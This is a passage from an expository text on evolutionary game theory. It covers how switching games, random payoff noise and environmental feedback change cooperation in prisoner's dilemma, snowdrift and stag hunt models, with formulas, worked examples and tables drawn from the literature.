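Cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma can survive through imitation only by luck. Their expected share still falls, so the probability that they take over can't be greater than their initial share. Mertikopoulos and Viossat's imitation equation also covers a form of pairwise comparison, for which Wang and colleagues found no effect of noise. The results differ because each shock moves the whole population at once in Mertikopoulos and Viossat's model, whereas Wang and colleagues let only one individual update before the next shock arrives, so the shocks largely cancel out.

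Real environments often stay good or bad for a while. Wang and colleagues let each shock resemble the previous one and found qualitatively the same results, as long as the environment still changed quickly compared with the population. When it changed much more slowly, the distribution of behaviour differed but still included outcomes that are impossible without noise. Random shocks can also combine with feedback from the players' own behaviour. In simulations of this in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons* (2026), stronger unbiased noise generally made coexistence more stable.

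## How does chance in a small population alter the effect of switching?

In an infinite population, the averaged game of the three-game chain keeps 10 per cent of players cooperating indefinitely. In a population of 50 or 100 without mutation, one type eventually takes over. A single cooperator's chance of taking over can depend on which game the population is playing when the cooperator appears and how long that game lasts.

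### A joint chain for cooperators and games

When games switch, the pair (i, g), where i is the number of cooperators and g is the current game, forms a Markov chain. The number of cooperators alone generally does not, because the chance of gaining or losing a cooperator depends on the current game. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, analysed this chain for any number of games.

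In each time step, the population gains a cooperator with probability u(i, g) or loses one with probability d(i, g). The game changes from g to h with probability m(g, h), whatever the players do. Let φ(i, g) be the probability that cooperators take over from state (i, g). It must equal the average of the same probability one step later:

φ(i, g) = Σ_h m(g, h) [u(i, g) φ(i + 1, h) + d(i, g) φ(i − 1, h) + (1 − u(i, g) − d(i, g)) φ(i, h)].

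The sum runs over every game h, including g itself. The boundary values are φ(0, g) = 0 and φ(N, g) = 1.

There is one linear equation for each game and each number of cooperators from 1 to N − 1, so three games and N = 100 give 297 equations. To solve them, Ashcroft and colleagues treat the values for a single cooperator as unknowns, express the values for two, three and more cooperators in terms of them, and then choose the unknowns so that φ(N, g) = 1 in every game. The algebraic solution has so many terms that it is practical only for fairly small N. Solving the equations numerically takes much less computation. Each equation links only neighbouring values of i, so the number of operations grows in proportion to N times the cube of the number of games.

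Similar equations give the average time until one type takes over. Each has an extra 1 on the right-hand side for the step just taken, and both boundary values are zero.

### The one-third rule

For a fixed game under weak selection, the fixation formula reduces to a simple condition on the payoffs. Let A(j) be the cooperators' payoff advantage over defectors when there are j cooperators. Each γ_j is then about 1 − δA(j), and the formula for ρ_C becomes

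ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/N²) Σ_j (N − j) A(j),

where j runs from 1 to N − 1. The weight N − j is the number of products in the original formula that contain γ_j. With these weights, the average value of j is (N + 1)/3. Since A(j) is a straight line in j, its weighted average is simply its value at that point. In a large population, only the advantage at one third cooperators therefore matters, and it is positive when

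R + 2S > T + 2P.

This is the one-third rule. Traulsen and Hauert explain it intuitively: during an invasion, an invader meets its own type about one third of the time and the other type about two thirds of the time. The same calculation gives the size of the effect:

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + δ[(R − T)/6 + (S − P)/3].

In a stag hunt, the rule requires a tipping point below one third. In a snowdrift game, it requires a stable share of cooperators above one third. (Traulsen and Hauert's wording puts the snowdrift threshold at two thirds, but their own inequality gives one third.)

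The rule holds only when Nδ is much smaller than 1. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes the rule as well established for a very wide class of models from population genetics, although some processes violate it. The rule can also fail in a growing population, where *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) finds that stronger selection can help a mutant even when the tipping point is above one third.

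The averaged payoff table for the three games has R = 1, S = 1/30, T = 1.3 and P = 0. Cooperation fails the test because R + 2S, about 1.07, is less than T + 2P, which is 1.3. Selection favours cooperators only while they make up less than 10 per cent of the population, and opposes them above that share.

How low r must be therefore depends heavily on the standard for success. With b = 1.5 and the same shares of time, cooperators persist in an infinite population if r is below 4/7. They satisfy the one-third rule only if r is below 1/3. For ρ_C to exceed ρ_D, which requires R + S > T + P in a large population, r must be below 3/14.

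### Why speed doesn't matter under weak selection

Under weak selection, applying a rule for fixed games to the average of the switching games gives the right answer at any switching speed, provided that the chain of games starts at its stationary distribution.

To see why, consider the expected share of cooperators. The process ends with a share of 1 or 0, so the expected final share is the fixation probability. The share starts at 1/N, and the difference is the sum of the expected changes in all the steps. If one individual at a time reproduces in proportion to fitness and replaces a random individual, the expected change in one step is approximately

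(δ/N) x(1 − x) A_g(x),

where x = i/N and A_g(x) is the cooperators' advantage in game g.

This change is proportional to δ, so to first order we can calculate how often the population visits each state as though δ were zero. With δ = 0, the game does not affect births and deaths, so the number of cooperators is independent of the current game. If the games start in their stationary distribution, they also stay in it. We can then replace A_g(x) with its average over the games, which is the advantage in the averaged game because A_g(x) is linear in the payoffs. The result does not depend on how long each game lasts.

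The three-game chain provides a check. In a large population with b = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the formula for the size of the effect gives these results.

| Game | Share of time | ρ_C minus 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | 8/15 | −δ/12 |
| Snowdrift | 4/15 | +δ/12 |
| Stag hunt | 3/15 | −δ/12 |
| Weighted average of the three results | | −7δ/180 |
| Averaged game | | −7δ/180 |

If switching is so slow that the game stays the same until cooperators take over or die out, a cooperator's chance of taking over depends on the game in which it appears. The average chance over many such cooperators is the same as with fast switching. So under weak selection, if the starting game is drawn from the stationary distribution, switching never makes a takeover more likely than it is in the best single game for cooperators.

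The effect of switching speed depends on which game is being played when cooperators first appear. If they always appeared during the snowdrift game, slow switching would help them, because fast switching would soon move them into the other games.

The argument also assumes that the payoffs stay the same size as δ becomes small. Wang and colleagues instead let random payoff shocks grow in proportion to 1/√δ, so their effect remains in the first-order result:

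ρ_C ≈ 1/N + δ[(R − T)/6 + (S − P)/3 + F²/12 − (G − F)²/120].

Here F and G are the standard deviations of the shocks to S − P and R − T, multiplied by √δ and given signs that show whether the shocks move together. In the donation game, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if F² − G² is greater than 12c. In an infinite population playing a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the same kind of noise never raises the stable share of cooperators above one half. But the shocks must be very large for ρ_C to exceed ρ_D. With c = 1, δ = 0.1 and no shock to R − T, the standard deviation of S − P must be about 11 times the cost of cooperating.

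### Why speed matters under stronger selection

Under stronger selection, the switching speed affects the fixation probability because each game changes the number of cooperators that the next game acts on. The second-order terms in this probability contain products of the payoff advantages at two different times. The average of these products depends on how likely the population is to be playing the same game at both times, which depends on the switching speed.

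Suppose 100 players use pairwise comparison. In a mild game, defectors always earn 0.2 more than cooperators, and in a harsh game they earn 1.8 more. Each game is played half the time. If the game is drawn independently at each step, we can use the ordinary fixation formula with averaged transition probabilities. If switching is extremely slow, we can average the fixation probabilities of the two fixed games.

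| Selection strength δ | ρ_C, very fast switching | ρ_C, very slow switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.951% | 0.952% |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.16% |

At δ = 0.001, the speed of switching makes almost no difference. At δ = 0.1, a cooperator is more than 300 times as likely to take over the population under slow switching as under fast switching. The probability of a takeover falls almost exponentially as the cooperators' disadvantage grows, so a mild game raises it far more than a harsh game lowers it. Under slow switching, almost all takeovers happen when the population stays in the mild game, while under fast switching cooperators also have to survive the harsh one.

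### Noise in the prisoner's dilemma

Assaf, Mobilia and Roberts (2013) studied a similar effect with continuous noise in *Cooperation dilemma in finite populations under fluctuating environments*. In their model, a mixed population plays a donation game, and the strength of selection varies randomly for everyone, with mean δ₀, standard deviation σ and typical fluctuation time τ. If cooperators start as a share x₀ of the population, their chance of taking over without noise is roughly exp[−Nδ₀c(1 − x₀)], which falls exponentially as the population size N grows.

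To calculate the effect of noise, Assaf and colleagues used a modified population in which the share of cooperators can't fall below x₀. Cooperators always take over in the end, but only after a very long wait. The inverse of the average wait has the same leading behaviour as the fixation probability in the original population. They then calculated the wait from the most likely combination of random births, deaths and environmental fluctuations that ends in a takeover. For short-lived fluctuations, with τ much smaller than 1/δ₀, the result is

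ln φ ≈ −Nδ₀c ∫ du/[1 + c²Nσ²τu(1 − u)],

with the integral running from x₀ to 1. Noise makes the denominator larger and a takeover more likely. For example, take N = 2,000, c = 1, δ₀ = σ = 0.01, τ = 25 and a starting share of 25 per cent. The formula gives a chance of about 3 in 10,000, compared with about 3 in 10 million without noise.

When the noise is strong, the chance that cooperators take over falls as a power of N instead of exponentially. In simulations that started with 25 per cent cooperators, it fell roughly as N^(−3.4), close to the theoretical exponent of −10/3. Cooperators take over in the rare runs where selection is weak or reversed for long enough.

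With strong noise, the probability of a takeover rises with τ until τ reaches about 1/δ₀, then falls in proportion to 1/τ. The fall depends on starting the calculation with selection at its mean strength, because in a slowly changing environment the cooperators then usually die out before selection weakens. If the starting strength were drawn from the stationary distribution instead, and σ equalled δ₀, selection would already favour cooperators in about 16 per cent of populations at the start.

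Those periods of reversed selection make the result less relevant to the prisoner's dilemma, because when δ is negative, the type with the lower payoff reproduces more, so cooperators have the higher fitness. Assaf and colleagues also considered noise in the ratio c/b, keeping the ratio between 0 and 1 so that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Their theory again predicts a power law when the noise is strong enough, but the exponent can be extreme. With δ = 0.01, b = 1.25, τ = 25 and a ratio that averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the power law applies only when N is well above 25,000. The exponent is then about −256, so in practice the cooperators never take over.

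### Switching between coexistence and coordination

Ashcroft and colleagues applied their joint chain to a population of 50, in which one individual at a time reproduces and replaces another, with δ = 0.5. They used two games with R = P = 1. In the coexistence game, S = 1.5 and T = 1.9, so greed and fear have the same signs as in a snowdrift game. In the coordination game, S = 0.5 and T = 0.1, which gives the signs of a stag hunt. Neither game is a social dilemma, because mutual cooperation gives no higher payoff than mutual defection, and Ashcroft and colleagues call the two types mutants and residents. In both games, selection changes direction at about 36 per cent mutants.

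They found that a single mutant was most likely to take over when the two games had roughly equal shares of time, and that its chance was then higher than in either game alone. The ordinary fixation formula gives a chance of 0.2 per cent in the coexistence game alone and 0.6 per cent in the coordination game alone. With fast, even switching, the payoff differences cancel and the mutant's chance is close to the neutral value of 1/50, or 2 per cent.

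The coexistence game protects the mutants while they are rare, and the coordination game helps them reach fixation once they are common. Switching has this effect only under fairly strong selection. Under weak selection, the result would lie between those of the two fixed games. The effect also depends on the proportion of mutants at which selection changes direction. If that proportion is close to zero, mutants do best when the population spends nearly all its time in the coordination game. If it is close to 100 per cent, they do best in the coexistence game.

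The starting game affected a mutant's chance of taking over when the probability of leaving the coexistence game was below about 0.1 per step and the probability of returning to it was 0.01. Mutants that appeared in the coexistence game then had a better chance. The starting game had little effect on how long successful takeovers took, because successful mutants that began in the coordination game had usually left it early. Takeovers were faster when the population spent a larger share of its time in the coordination game. The average takeover time grows with the logarithm of N in a fixed coordination game, but exponentially with N in a fixed coexistence game.

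Ashcroft and colleagues found that the exact equations matched simulations over the whole range of switching speeds. Averaging the transition probabilities reproduced the general pattern but was accurate only when switching was fast.

They also added mutation, so that neither type could disappear for good. The population then had a long-run distribution, which they calculated numerically from the joint chain. When switching was moderately slow, this distribution had a peak near zero mutants, which was absent in both fixed games. The average of the two fixed games' distributions did not show this peak, and neither did the fast-switching approximation.

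### When population size also changes

Changing conditions often alter population size as well as payoffs. Mobilia (2026), in *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments*, modelled two microbial strains, one of which reproduces slightly more slowly. The environment moves step by step among several levels of food supply, each with its own carrying capacity, the population size it can support.

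If the food supply changes slowly compared with selection, the slower strain's chance of taking over is the average of its chances at each fixed capacity. If it changes quickly, the population behaves as though it had a constant capacity equal to the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean appears because each individual's death rate is proportional to population size divided by capacity, so fast changes average the inverse of the capacity. For a strain that reproduces 2 per cent more slowly and starts as half the population, with equal time at each level, Mobilia's formulas give these chances of taking over:

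| Carrying capacities | Fast switching | Slow switching |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 450 | 29% | 19% |
| 50, 250, 450 | 24% | 15% |
| 50, 70, 450 | 30% | 24% |

Mobilia's simulations, with 100,000 runs for each setting, closely matched the two approximations. A constant capacity of 250 would give the slower strain a chance of only 7 per cent. Fluctuations in capacity help it because randomness matters more when the population is small. An intermediate level of food can raise or lower the strain's chance, depending on the capacity at that level.

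Fast switching is better for the weaker type here because it keeps the population from growing large enough for selection to dominate. In the earlier example with mild and harsh games, slow switching was better for cooperators because fast switching prevented them from avoiding the harsh game.

Mobilia's strains don't play a game, but the results apply approximately to the donation game in a mixed population, where cooperators also have a constant disadvantage. The results would not apply if cooperation increased the food supply, because the carrying capacity would then depend on the number of cooperators.

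## What happens when the population's own behaviour changes the game for everyone?

If cooperation increases the food supply, the players' behaviour changes the payoffs they face next. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) proposed a widely used model of this feedback in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*. In one of their examples, vaccine refusals lead to outbreaks, which change people's reasons to vaccinate.

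The model follows the share of cooperators, x, and the condition of the environment, n, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). Let R₀, S₀, T₀ and P₀ be the payoffs in a depleted environment and R₁, S₁, T₁ and P₁ those in a rich one. In between, each payoff is a weighted average, such as R = (1 − n)R₀ + nR₁. The two variables change according to

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)],

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

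The first equation is the replicator equation with payoffs that depend on n. In the second, defectors deplete the environment at rate 1 and cooperators restore it at rate θ. The factor n(1 − n) keeps n between 0 and 1. When ε is small, the environment changes slowly compared with behaviour.

Both variables can stay constant at the four corners, where everyone cooperates or everyone defects and the environment is fully rich or fully depleted. They can also stay constant at an interior point where θx = 1 − x, which makes the share of cooperators 1/(1 + θ). If cooperators restore the environment twice as fast as defectors deplete it, this share is one third. It falls as cooperators become more effective, because fewer are needed to balance the damage. The payoffs affect only the condition of the environment at this point, not the share of cooperators.

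### The game between rich and poor

Weitz and colleagues concentrate on the case where a rich environment gives a prisoner's dilemma and a depleted one gives a harmony game. As the environment improves, greed and fear both go from negative to positive, but usually at different values of n. Between those values, the population plays a snowdrift game if greed changes sign first and a stag hunt if fear does.

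Weitz and colleagues proved that the interior point is unstable when

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀).

Rearranging this inequality shows that it holds exactly when fear changes sign first. The population therefore oscillates if the middle game is a stag hunt, and reaches a stable mix if it is a snowdrift game.

In one of their examples, S − P = 0.25 − 0.5n and R − T = 1.5 − 2n. The game is a harmony game for n below 0.5, a stag hunt between 0.5 and 0.75, and a prisoner's dilemma above 0.75. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates in a poor environment. As the environment recovers, cooperators remain the large majority throughout the stag hunt range, because a rare defector earns less than they do. Above 0.75, defectors start to spread. Once they dominate, the environment deteriorates, and the few remaining cooperators cannot spread until n has fallen below 0.5. Cooperators then take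 over again and the cycle repeats. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons.

The cycle doesn't settle into a regular rhythm. It passes closer and closer to the four corners and stays longer near each one. The growth rates near the corners imply that each round eventually takes longer than the last by a factor of

(P₁ − S₁)(R₀ − T₀)/[(T₁ − R₁)(S₀ − P₀)],

which is 3 in this example. The log-odds of cooperation at the low point grow by the same factor. If cooperators fall to 1 per cent of the population in one round, they fall to roughly one in a million in the next. In a finite population without mutation, one type would soon die out and the oscillation would end.

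With a snowdrift game in the middle, the share of cooperators adjusts gradually as the environment changes, and both variables settle at the interior point. On the border between the two cases, greed and fear change sign at the same n. Weitz and colleagues get this case by using R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1 in the rich environment and swapping the two rows of the table in the depleted one, so that each strategy earns what the other used to earn. With θ = 2, dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

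n(1 − n)[x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²]^ε

never changes. The population then circles the interior point forever, at a distance set by where it started.

Weitz and colleagues also varied the game in the depleted environment while keeping the prisoner's dilemma in the rich one. They found that a population can avoid collapse only if S₀ exceeds P₀, meaning that when everyone else defects in a depleted environment, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting. This condition is not sufficient in a depleted snowdrift game, where the environment recovers only if the stable share of cooperators is large enough for restoration to exceed damage.

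| Game in the depleted environment | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt | Everyone defects and the environment stays depleted |
| Snowdrift, with a stable share below 1/(1 + θ) | Both types survive, but the environment stays depleted |
| Snowdrift, with a stable share above 1/(1 + θ) | Stable mix in a partly restored environment |
| Harmony, with a snowdrift game in between | Stable mix in a partly restored environment |
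| Harmony, with a stag hunt in between | Oscillating tragedy |

### How quickly the environment responds

Weitz and colleagues' condition for oscillation does not depend on the speed ε. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) showed that this is true only when the environment changes solely through the players' actions. Fish stocks regrow and pollutants decay on their own. When Tilman and colleagues included such processes, whether the system oscillated depended on ε.

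In their model, one strategy has a low impact on the environment and the other a high impact, which correspond to cooperation and defection here. They rescale the environment so that n = 1 is the level it would reach if everyone chose low impact, and n = 0 the level if everyone chose high impact. For a pollutant with a decay rate of 1, this gives

dn/dt = ε(x − n).

The environment therefore moves towards the level that matches current behaviour. A renewable resource follows a similar equation, but its speed of change varies with n.

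Tilman and colleagues describe the payoff differences as incentives to lead or follow a change in behaviour. In a rich environment, greed (T₁ − R₁) is the incentive to lead a "gold rush" by exploiting the resource first, and fear (P₁ − S₁) is the incentive to follow one. In a poor environment, S₀ − P₀ is the incentive to lead an environmental movement, and R₀ − T₀ is the incentive to follow it. If neither kind of change is worth leading, everyone ends up choosing low impact or everyone ends up choosing high impact, depending on where the population started. If both are worth leading, neither uniform population is stable, so the population either settles at a mix of the two behaviours or cycles.

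Cycles again require the incentives to follow to outweigh the incentives to lead, by the same inequality as in Weitz and colleagues' model. But the environment must also be slow enough. Let D = R − S − T + P, calculated from the payoffs at the interior point. D measures how much the advantage of cooperating rises with the share of cooperators if the environment stays fixed, and it is positive in a stag hunt and negative in a snowdrift game. With both changes worth leading, linearising the pollutant model shows that the mix is stable if

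ε > x(1 − x)D.

The condition always holds in a snowdrift game. In a stag hunt, a chance increase in cooperators makes cooperating more attractive, which pushes the population further from the mix. But the extra cooperators also improve the environment, which makes defecting more attractive. If the environment changes quickly enough, this second effect can stop the first before the population has moved far from the mix.

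In one of Tilman and colleagues' examples, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and the incentives to lead and follow an environmental movement are 1 and 3. The interior point is at 58 per cent cooperators, where the game is a stag hunt with D = 0.27. The critical speed is therefore about 0.065. The population settles at 58 per cent cooperators above this speed and approaches a limit cycle (a repeating loop of constant size and period) below it.

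Slowly changing environments don't always lead to lasting cycles. In another example from Tilman and colleagues, greed is slightly negative in a rich environment, so full cooperation is stable there. When the environment changes quickly, many starting points lead to a mix with 41 per cent cooperators. At intermediate speeds, the population either cycles or reaches full cooperation. When the environment changes more slowly still, the cycle disappears and every mixed population ends in full cooperation.

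Their model also explains why the simplest fishery doesn't cycle. A fisher's profit per unit of effort depends on the size of the stock and the cost of effort, and the number of others fishing hard affects it only by changing the stock. At any given stock, greed therefore equals fear and D is zero, so the population settles at a mix no matter how slowly the fish regrow. In their analysis, letting the price fall as the catch rises didn't produce cycles either, because the price change affects all fishers alike. Cycles could appear when a fishing method became more efficient as more people used it, since this strengthens the incentive to follow.

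Tilman and colleagues explain the difference from the earlier model by treating the environment as many small parts, each of which changes state when the share of cooperators passes its own threshold. Weitz and colleagues' equation is the limit in which all the thresholds are identical. Any spread in the thresholds gives the environment some tendency to settle, so speed matters again. The endless circling in the border case also disappears, so it depends on an exact balance that a real environment is unlikely to have.

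Speed also matters when the resource varies from place to place. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports simulations of a spatial prisoner's dilemma in which the system reached an equilibrium instead of oscillating when the resource updated fast enough.

### An environment that responds at once

If the environment adjusts instantly, n always equals x in the pollutant model, so a single equation is enough. Chen, Zhang and Li analyse this case with the swapped rows that Weitz and colleagues used. When everyone cooperates, the payoffs are the usual R, S, T and P. When everyone defects, the rows are swapped, so a cooperator earns T against a cooperator and P against a defector, while a defector earns R against a cooperator and S against a defector. In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two tables, with weight x on the usual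 one.

In the usual table, the advantage of cooperating is

A(x) = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

Swapping the rows changes it to −A(x). The weighted average is xA(x) − (1 − x)A(x), or (2x − 1)A(x), so the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[(S − P) + x(R − T − S + P)].

This is the equation for the fixed game multiplied by 2x − 1, so the share of cooperators moves in the same direction as in the fixed game when they are in the majority and in the opposite direction when they are in the minority.

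Swapping the rows reverses the signs of both greed and fear, so a prisoner's dilemma becomes a harmony game, a snowdrift game becomes a stag hunt, and vice versa. The signs of the two factors determine the outcomes, where x* is again the interior point of the fixed game.

| Game when all cooperate | Game when all defect | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony | ½ from any mixed start |
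| Snowdrift | Stag hunt | The larger of ½ and x*, or 0 if the start is below both |
| Stag hunt | Snowdrift | 1 if the start is above both ½ and x*, otherwise the smaller of the two |
| Harmony | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 if the start is above ½, 0 if below |

The even mix in the prisoner's dilemma follows from Chen, Zhang and Li's choice of tables, although they describe it as robust because it doesn't depend on the payoffs or the starting point. They assume that defection stops being the better choice when cooperators are scarce, and the two tables cancel exactly at one half because they are mirror images with weights x and 1 − x. If the payoff differences in the depleted environment were twice as large, the stable share of cooperators would be two thirds. If the weight on the usual table were x² instead of x, it would be 71 per cent.

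The swap also explains their finding that more "punishment" supports cooperation. Punishment here means the payoff P for mutual defection, so raising it makes mutual defection more rewarding in the usual table. But in the swapped table, P is what a cooperator earns against a defector, so a higher P helps cooperators when they are rare.

Chen, Zhang and Li tested the equation on a square lattice of 10,000 players, each of whom interacted with four neighbours and almost always copied a neighbour who earned more. Their results for R = 3 and S = 1 compare with the equation as follows.

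| Game when all cooperate | Mixed population | Lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, P = 2) | 50% | about 35% |
| Snowdrift (T = 3.5, P = 0) | 67% or 0%, depending on the start | about 20% or 4% |
| Snowdrift (T = 4.5, P = 0) | 50% or 0% | about 15% or 2% |
| Stag hunt (T = 2.5, P = 2) | 100% or 50% | 100% |
| Harmony (T = 2, P = 0) | 100% or 0% | 100% from starts above 10% |

Chen, Zhang and Li conclude that the lattice agrees with the theory, but the agreement is loose. The prisoner's dilemma has a single mixed outcome in both settings, and the final state didn't depend on whether cooperators started in one block or scattered at random. But the shares differ considerably, and the lattice removes the less cooperative outcome in the stag hunt and harmony cases. They attribute the survival of cooperation on the lattice to clusters of cooperators, which doesn't explain why the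 lattice has less cooperation than the mixed population in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Stable mixes in a stag hunt

Quetti, Civilini and colleagues, in *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation*, study a more general version of instantaneous feedback. They fix R = 1 and P = 0, then choose any one game for full defection and any other for full cooperation. The current game is the average of these two games, weighted by the share of cooperators. The model is intended for social and financial settings where incentives respond to behaviour without a separate resource.

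When the game at full cooperation is a prisoner's dilemma with greed and fear both equal to 1, the population reaches a stable mix of cooperators and defectors if fear is negative at full defection. The game at full defection is then a harmony or snowdrift game. When the game at full cooperation is instead a harmony game with greed and fear both equal to −1, cooperation reinforces itself and no mix is stable, so the population ends in full cooperation or full defection.

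In some of the stable mixes, the population ends up playing a stag hunt. Quetti and colleagues call these "chimera games", because a fixed stag hunt has no stable mix. In their worked example, greed and fear are −0.9 and −0.7 at full defection and both 1 at full cooperation. The population settles at 44 per cent cooperators, where greed is about −0.06 and fear about 0.05, which makes the game a stag hunt.

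We can see that this mix is stable by adding a few cooperators, which raises their share by a small amount η. If the game stayed fixed, η would grow at a rate of 0.028, as expected in a stag hunt. But the extra cooperators also move the game towards the prisoner's dilemma, which contributes a rate of −0.441. The total is −0.413, so η shrinks and the population returns to the mix. This is the same balance as in Tilman and colleagues' model with a very fast environment. A chimera game therefore doesn't contradict the theory of fixed games, which only applies when the payoff table stays the same.

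Quetti and colleagues then let the game depend on the share of cooperators a time τ earlier. Institutions often react late in this way, for example when an online platform revises its rules after a period of monitoring. Near the mix, the deviation now follows

dη/dt = αη(t) + γη(t − τ),

where α = 0.028 is the effect of current behaviour within the game and γ = −0.441 is the effect of past behaviour on the game. The delay doesn't move the mix, but it can make it unstable. When γ is negative and larger in size than α, oscillations begin at the critical delay

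τ_c = arccos(−α/γ)/√(γ² − α²).

The threshold delay in the example is 3.43 units of time. With a longer delay, the game keeps responding to an outdated level of cooperation. Cooperators keep spreading under incentives set when they were scarcer, overshoot the equilibrium mix, and then decline for too long. Near the threshold, one oscillation takes about 14 units of time, roughly four times the delay. Simulations of finite mixed populations also showed oscillations that persisted and grew larger once the delay reached about the predicted threshold.

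A fixed delay can destabilise more kinds of mix than a slow environment can. In the pollutant model, a mix can become unstable only if α is positive, which means the game is a stag hunt. With a fixed delay, α can also be negative, so a mix in a snowdrift game can start to oscillate if the feedback is strong enough.

The feedback may also be weak until cooperation becomes common. Quetti and colleagues model this by weighting the second game by x^λ, with λ greater than 1. With a prisoner's dilemma at full cooperation, a larger λ raises the stable share of cooperators because the temptation to defect appears at a higher level of cooperation. It can also create a stable mix of cooperators and defectors where proportional feedback (λ = 1) gives full defection. One example has a stag hunt with greed of −1 and fear of 0.05 at full defection, and the same prisoner's dilemma as before at full cooperation.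 Cooperators always disappear when λ = 1, but when λ = 2 they disappear only if they start below about 5 per cent, and otherwise settle at 61 per cent.

Quetti and colleagues suggest applications including electronic markets, where traders who supply liquidity also create opportunities for faster traders to exploit them. They offer these as illustrations and don't fit the model to market data.

### When the population can grow and shrink

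Depleting a shared resource can also reduce the number of players. In Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), *Three-state coevolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedback*, each site on a 400 × 400 lattice holds a cooperator, a defector or nobody. Players play a donation game with a benefit of 1 and a cost r, and this table never changes. The environment affects survival instead. When the simulation selects an individual with average payoff π, the individual dies with probability

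1/(1 + n e^(10π)).

An individual's odds of surviving are n e^(10π), and a poorer environment reduces everyone's odds by the same factor. Neighbours' offspring fill empty sites and occasionally mutate to the other strategy. Cooperators improve the environment and defectors damage it.

With r = 0.3 and an environment that changes quickly, the population is usually sparse and its environment poor. Occasionally, some cooperators happen to form a tight cluster. They die less often because they help each other, and as they multiply, the environment improves and the population grows. Defectors then invade the clusters, and both the environment and the population collapse again. These bursts of growth come at irregular intervals, but they are most regular at an intermediate mutation rate, which also gives the largest average population and the best average environment. Physicists call it coherence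 resonance when a moderate amount of noise makes an irregular oscillation most regular.

When the environment changed more slowly, the population could stabilise. After a burst, the surroundings stayed good long enough for the surviving cooperators to win back territory from the defectors. The oscillations became smaller, and many small clusters of cooperators persisted. Slow change helps here because it gives clusters time to recover. Tilman and colleagues' mixed populations have no clusters, and in them a slow environment could instead destabilise a mix of strategies. The result also requires a mild dilemma. At r = 0.4, Chen, Wu and Guan found no such equilibrium at any of the speeds and mutation rates they tried.

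Even a stable mix of strategies fluctuates in a finite population. Wang, Li and Liu (2025) calculated the size of these fluctuations in *Stochastic fluctuations in an eco-evolutionary game dynamics with environmental feedbacks*, for births that depend on both payoffs and crowding. They write the number of individuals using each strategy as the sum of an average part proportional to the carrying capacity Ω and a random part proportional to √Ω. Substituting this sum into the equations for random births and deaths and keeping the largest terms gives the deterministic model for the average part and a linear equation for the fluctuations.

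If the mix is stable, the variance of each strategy's numbers settles at a value proportional to Ω. In the paper's example, two individuals who meet each receive −10 if their strategies match and 1 if they differ, so the rarer strategy always does better. With a death rate of 0.1 and Ω = 10,000, each strategy has about 3,000 individuals, with a standard deviation of about 30, or 1 per cent. With Ω = 100, each has about 30 individuals, and the standard deviation of 3 is 10 per cent of that number.

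The calculation applies only near a stable mix and when Ω is large, so it doesn't give the chance that a strategy dies out or describe the large swings of an oscillating tragedy. In this model, crowding reduces all four payoffs equally, so the feedback changes the population's size but not the type of game it plays.

### When the players' bodies change the game

The feedback can also work through an inherited trait, such as body size in the hunting model of Király and colleagues. In their numerical example, the game changes type as the predators grow because the payoffs change.

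A predator of size m, which can eat up to m and catches prey of mass m³, pays a cost of 0.1m to stalk or 0.2m to cooperate by chasing. The chance of a catch depends on both hunters' behaviour:

| Predator's behaviour | Partner stalks | Partner chases |
|---|---|---|
| Stalks | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Chases | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If the partner stalks, chasing raises a predator's own chance of a catch by 0.1 and costs an extra 0.1m. Below m = 1, the predator eats its whole catch, so chasing gains 0.1m³ of meat, which is less than the extra cost. Above m = 1, the predator can eat only m, so the gain from its own hunt equals the extra cost, and any advantage to chasing comes from the partner's leftovers. A chaser makes its partner's hunt more likely to succeed, so it scavenges with probability 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a stalker. Each opportunity to scavenge is worth m³ − m, so chasing has an advantage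 of 0.25(m³ − m). Fear is now negative, and the game has become a hawk-dove game.

If the partner chases, stalking is still better when m is low. Stalking saves effort and gives a slightly higher chance of a catch, which together are worth 0.125m. Chasing brings more leftovers, worth 0.125(m³ − m). These advantages are equal when m³ = 2m, which gives m = √2. Between the two thresholds, the stable probability of chasing is 2 − 2/m².

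Whether predators grow depends on how they currently hunt. When all predators stalk and m is below 1, a slightly larger mutant gains 0.3m² of meat and loses 0.1 in payoff per unit of extra size. Larger mutants therefore spread only if m is above 1/√3, or about 0.58. Above this same size, mutual chasing gives a higher payoff than mutual stalking and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but Király and colleagues note that the two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers they chose.

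Once every predator chases, an extra unit of size brings 0.64 units of food for 0.2 units of cost. The predators in this example therefore keep growing, and the game never returns to a prisoner's dilemma.

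## What changes when the same players meet again and remember what happened?

In the large mixed populations above, players treat every partner alike, and cooperators disappear if every game is a prisoner's dilemma. But when the same two players keep meeting, a player may cooperate because defecting would lose them more in later rounds than it gains now.

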